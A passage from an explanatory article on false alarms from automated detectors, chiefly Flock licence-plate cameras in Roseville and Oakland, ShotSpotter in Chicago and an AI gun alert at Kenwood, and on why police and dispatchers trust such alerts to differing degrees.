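Flock Safety sells cameras that read the number plates of passing cars and alert the police if a plate is on a list, such as a list of stolen cars. Police in Roseville, California, analysed 1,427 alerts from 2023 and 2024 and found that the camera had misread the plate in 71% of the alerts about stolen cars or cars linked to a felony. Business Insider obtained the result, and *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time* (Dellinger, 2026) summarises it.

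Flock calls that figure a mischaracterisation. It says that in good conditions its cameras read more than 96% of plates correctly, and that Roseville used older hardware and mounted its cameras higher and further from the road than Flock recommends. Both figures can be right, because so few passing cars are on the list. If one car in 10,000 is listed, and a camera misreads about one in 4,250 unlisted plates as a listed one, 71% of its alerts will be wrong. Flock also says the cameras have improved a lot since then, but Roseville's police dispute this.

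Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town* notes that the cameras also failed to alert police to some wanted vehicles.

Roseville's police officers complained to Flock dozens of times over four years but still use the cameras. Carscoops (2026) reports that the police say the system helps solve crimes. Roseville Police Department tells residents that an alert is never the sole reason for a stop, and that officers need independent grounds for suspicion before they act. The department says it hasn't stopped or arrested anyone because of a misread plate.

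This check is better than ringing a skier back, because an officer who gets close enough can read the plate herself and catch the camera's mistakes. But it doesn't help if the list is wrong, or if the car is the right one and the driver has done nothing wrong.

Police elsewhere have been less careful. The Institute for Justice (2026), an American civil-liberties law firm, keeps a list of innocent drivers caught up in errors involving licence-plate cameras. Police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a motoring journalist for days over a misread plate, then detained him and his wife in a shop's car park. Dellinger counts at least 27 cases on the list and describes an Arkansas family whom police held at gunpoint because a camera had suggested their car was stolen. The list includes only cases that became public, so 27 may be an undercount for the more than 120,000 Flock cameras in use.

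Oakland's police cameras produced more than 1.09 million alerts in 2025, about 3,000 a day, according to Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. More than 620,000 concerned stolen cars or plates, and officers left some of the stolen-car alerts switched off because there were too many. Many of the alerts may have been correct, since one stolen car can pass a lot of cameras in a day, but the police couldn't have followed up 3,000 a day even if every alert was correct.

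### Why some responders hold back and others don't

Dispatchers in Grand County learned to take automated calls less seriously, and police in Roseville learned not to rely on a license plate alert alone. In Baltimore County, police acted on an alert that their own department had helped cancel.

One likely reason is that the dispatchers had more experience with false alarms. In ski country they heard dozens of false crash calls in a weekend, and they knew from the recorded voice what had made each call. The officers at Kenwood had much less chance to learn, because safety staff cancel nearly all the gun alerts before they reach the police. The officers also seem to have had no way of knowing that the report had started with a camera, so even one who distrusted the software would not have known to doubt the report.

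Officers also can't always tell afterwards whether an alert was false. Chicago's police used a gunfire detection system called ShotSpotter. PBS reports that the city's inspector general reviewed just over 50,000 alerts classified as probable gunshots and found evidence of a gun crime for only about 4,500, or 9%. Some of the rest were probably false, but in other cases someone may have fired a gun and left before the police arrived. False crash calls and license plate alerts are easier to identify, because rescuers find that the skier is fine or officers see that the plate is different.

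Who bears the consequences of a mistake probably matters too. A false call takes up a dispatcher's own time, so she has good reason to look for ways to spend less time on such calls. A principal loses little by reporting a false gun alert, but may feel responsible for a death after dismissing a real one. Students bear the fear and the handcuffing, and once that harm is counted, the response at Kenwood was far too strong.

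The students' lawyers propose that software automatically record every cancellation in the police dispatch system, that dispatchers be required to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and that dispatchers tell officers when a report came from an AI detector. The first two measures would probably have prevented the incident, because a dispatcher who looked up the alert at 7:17 would have found that staff had cancelled it more than ten minutes earlier. Nobody seems to have tested these measures.

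If most reports from detectors are false, telling officers where a report came from may make them careless about the few real ones. Having reviewers check the alerts first helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 alerts show a real gun, and reviewers pass on 95% of those and, by mistake, 0.5% of the rest. The police would then get 69 reports, 19 of them real. The reviewers would spare students nearly 10,000 needless police visits, but almost three-quarters of the remaining visits would still be false alarms.
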